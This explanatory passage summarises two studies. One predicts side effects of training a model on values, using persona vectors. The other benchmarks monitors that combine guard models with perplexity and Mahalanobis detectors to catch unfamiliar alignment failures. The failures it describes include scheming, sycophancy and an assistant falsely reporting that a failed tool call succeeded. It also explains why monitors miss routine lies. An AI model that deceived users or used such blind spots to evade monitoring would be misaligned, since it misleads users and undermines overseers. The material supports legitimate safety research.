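Testing for every possible side effect of a training set would take too long, so it would help to know in advance which are likely. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They cite a study in which making models more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A shop that trains its assistant to be courteous might likewise want to know whether it will also become less honest.

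One study trained separate copies of four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. It used either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies. It then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values support different actions.

Let a be the original model's score for following value v₂, and a′ its score after training on value v₁. If the score rises, the effect of the training is

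G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

G is the change in a score divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If the score starts at a, the denominator is 1 − a when the score rises and a when it falls. For example, if courtesy training raises the assistant's honesty score from 60% to 70%, G is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. If it lowers the score from 60% to 45%, G is −0.15/0.60, or −0.25. Calculating G for 49 training values and 66 test values gave a table of effects for each model and training method.

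To predict these effects before training, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of representing a value. One used only the similarity between written descriptions, while others used the model's internal activity. A persona vector, for instance, is the difference in average activity between replies that support a value and replies that oppose it. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, training on the first should strengthen the second.

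Predictions from the best internal methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for predictions from written descriptions. A designer who guesses side effects from the names and definitions of values may therefore do little better than chance.

With a correlation of 0.45, the predictions still rank many effects in the wrong order. This is partly because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on courtesy may affect honesty differently from how training on honesty affects courtesy. But the best possible symmetric prediction would reach a correlation of about 0.89, so symmetry explains only a small part of the shortfall. The method is accurate enough to suggest which side effects to test first, but not to replace the tests.

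Liu and colleagues also found that a model's resistance to adversarial prompts after training on a list of values depended on how similar the values' persona vectors were. The vectors formed similar patterns in different models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so a developer might be able to get useful predictions from a smaller model. However, all the training used SFT or DPO, and it is still unclear whether the predictions work for RL on scripted scenarios.

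### Detecting unfamiliar failures

Prediction and testing will miss some failures, so developers also use monitors to check conversations as they happen. One common kind is a guard model, a classifier trained on examples of safe and unsafe conversations. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such monitors detect failures that their training did not cover.

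Existing guard models have been trained on so many safety examples that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard model on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations and built seven test sets of failures excluded from that set. The failures included jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme sycophancy, scheming and lies about tool use. The researchers used a model to check samples for overlap. It flagged matches, usually in less than 1% of the training conversations, but most of these were mistakes.

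In one example, every tool call in the training data succeeds and is labelled "safe". In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model has learned that conversations with tool calls are safe, so it misses the lie. This is the same problem as the coin at the end of every level, except that here the guard model, rather than the agent, has learned the wrong rule.

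Feng and colleagues added detectors that look for unfamiliar conversations, whether or not they seem unsafe. One uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance,

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

where h represents the model's internal activity on the new conversation, μ is the average activity on familiar ones and Σ describes how that activity normally varies. A conversation gets a high score if it differs from the average in ways that familiar conversations rarely do. The combined monitor can raise an alarm because a conversation looks unsafe or because it looks unfamiliar.

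Combining a guard model with both detectors raised average recall, the share of failures detected, from 39% to 45%. Adding a detector helped more than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. The combined monitor still missed more than half of the failures. It could miss an assistant that tells an ordinary lie in a routine conversation, because the assistant may look neither unsafe nor unfamiliar.

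A detector that flags unfamiliar conversations can also flag harmless ones. Feng and colleagues measured these false alarms with a test set of safe conversations translated into Swahili. Developers can add harmless examples to the training data so that the detector stops flagging them, but they first have to find those examples among the alarms.

Suppose 100 of the shop's 100,000 conversations go wrong in an unfamiliar way, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. With 45% recall, it would catch 45 failures and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The shop's staff would read more than 20 conversations for each failure they found, and 55 misled customers would still go unnoticed.
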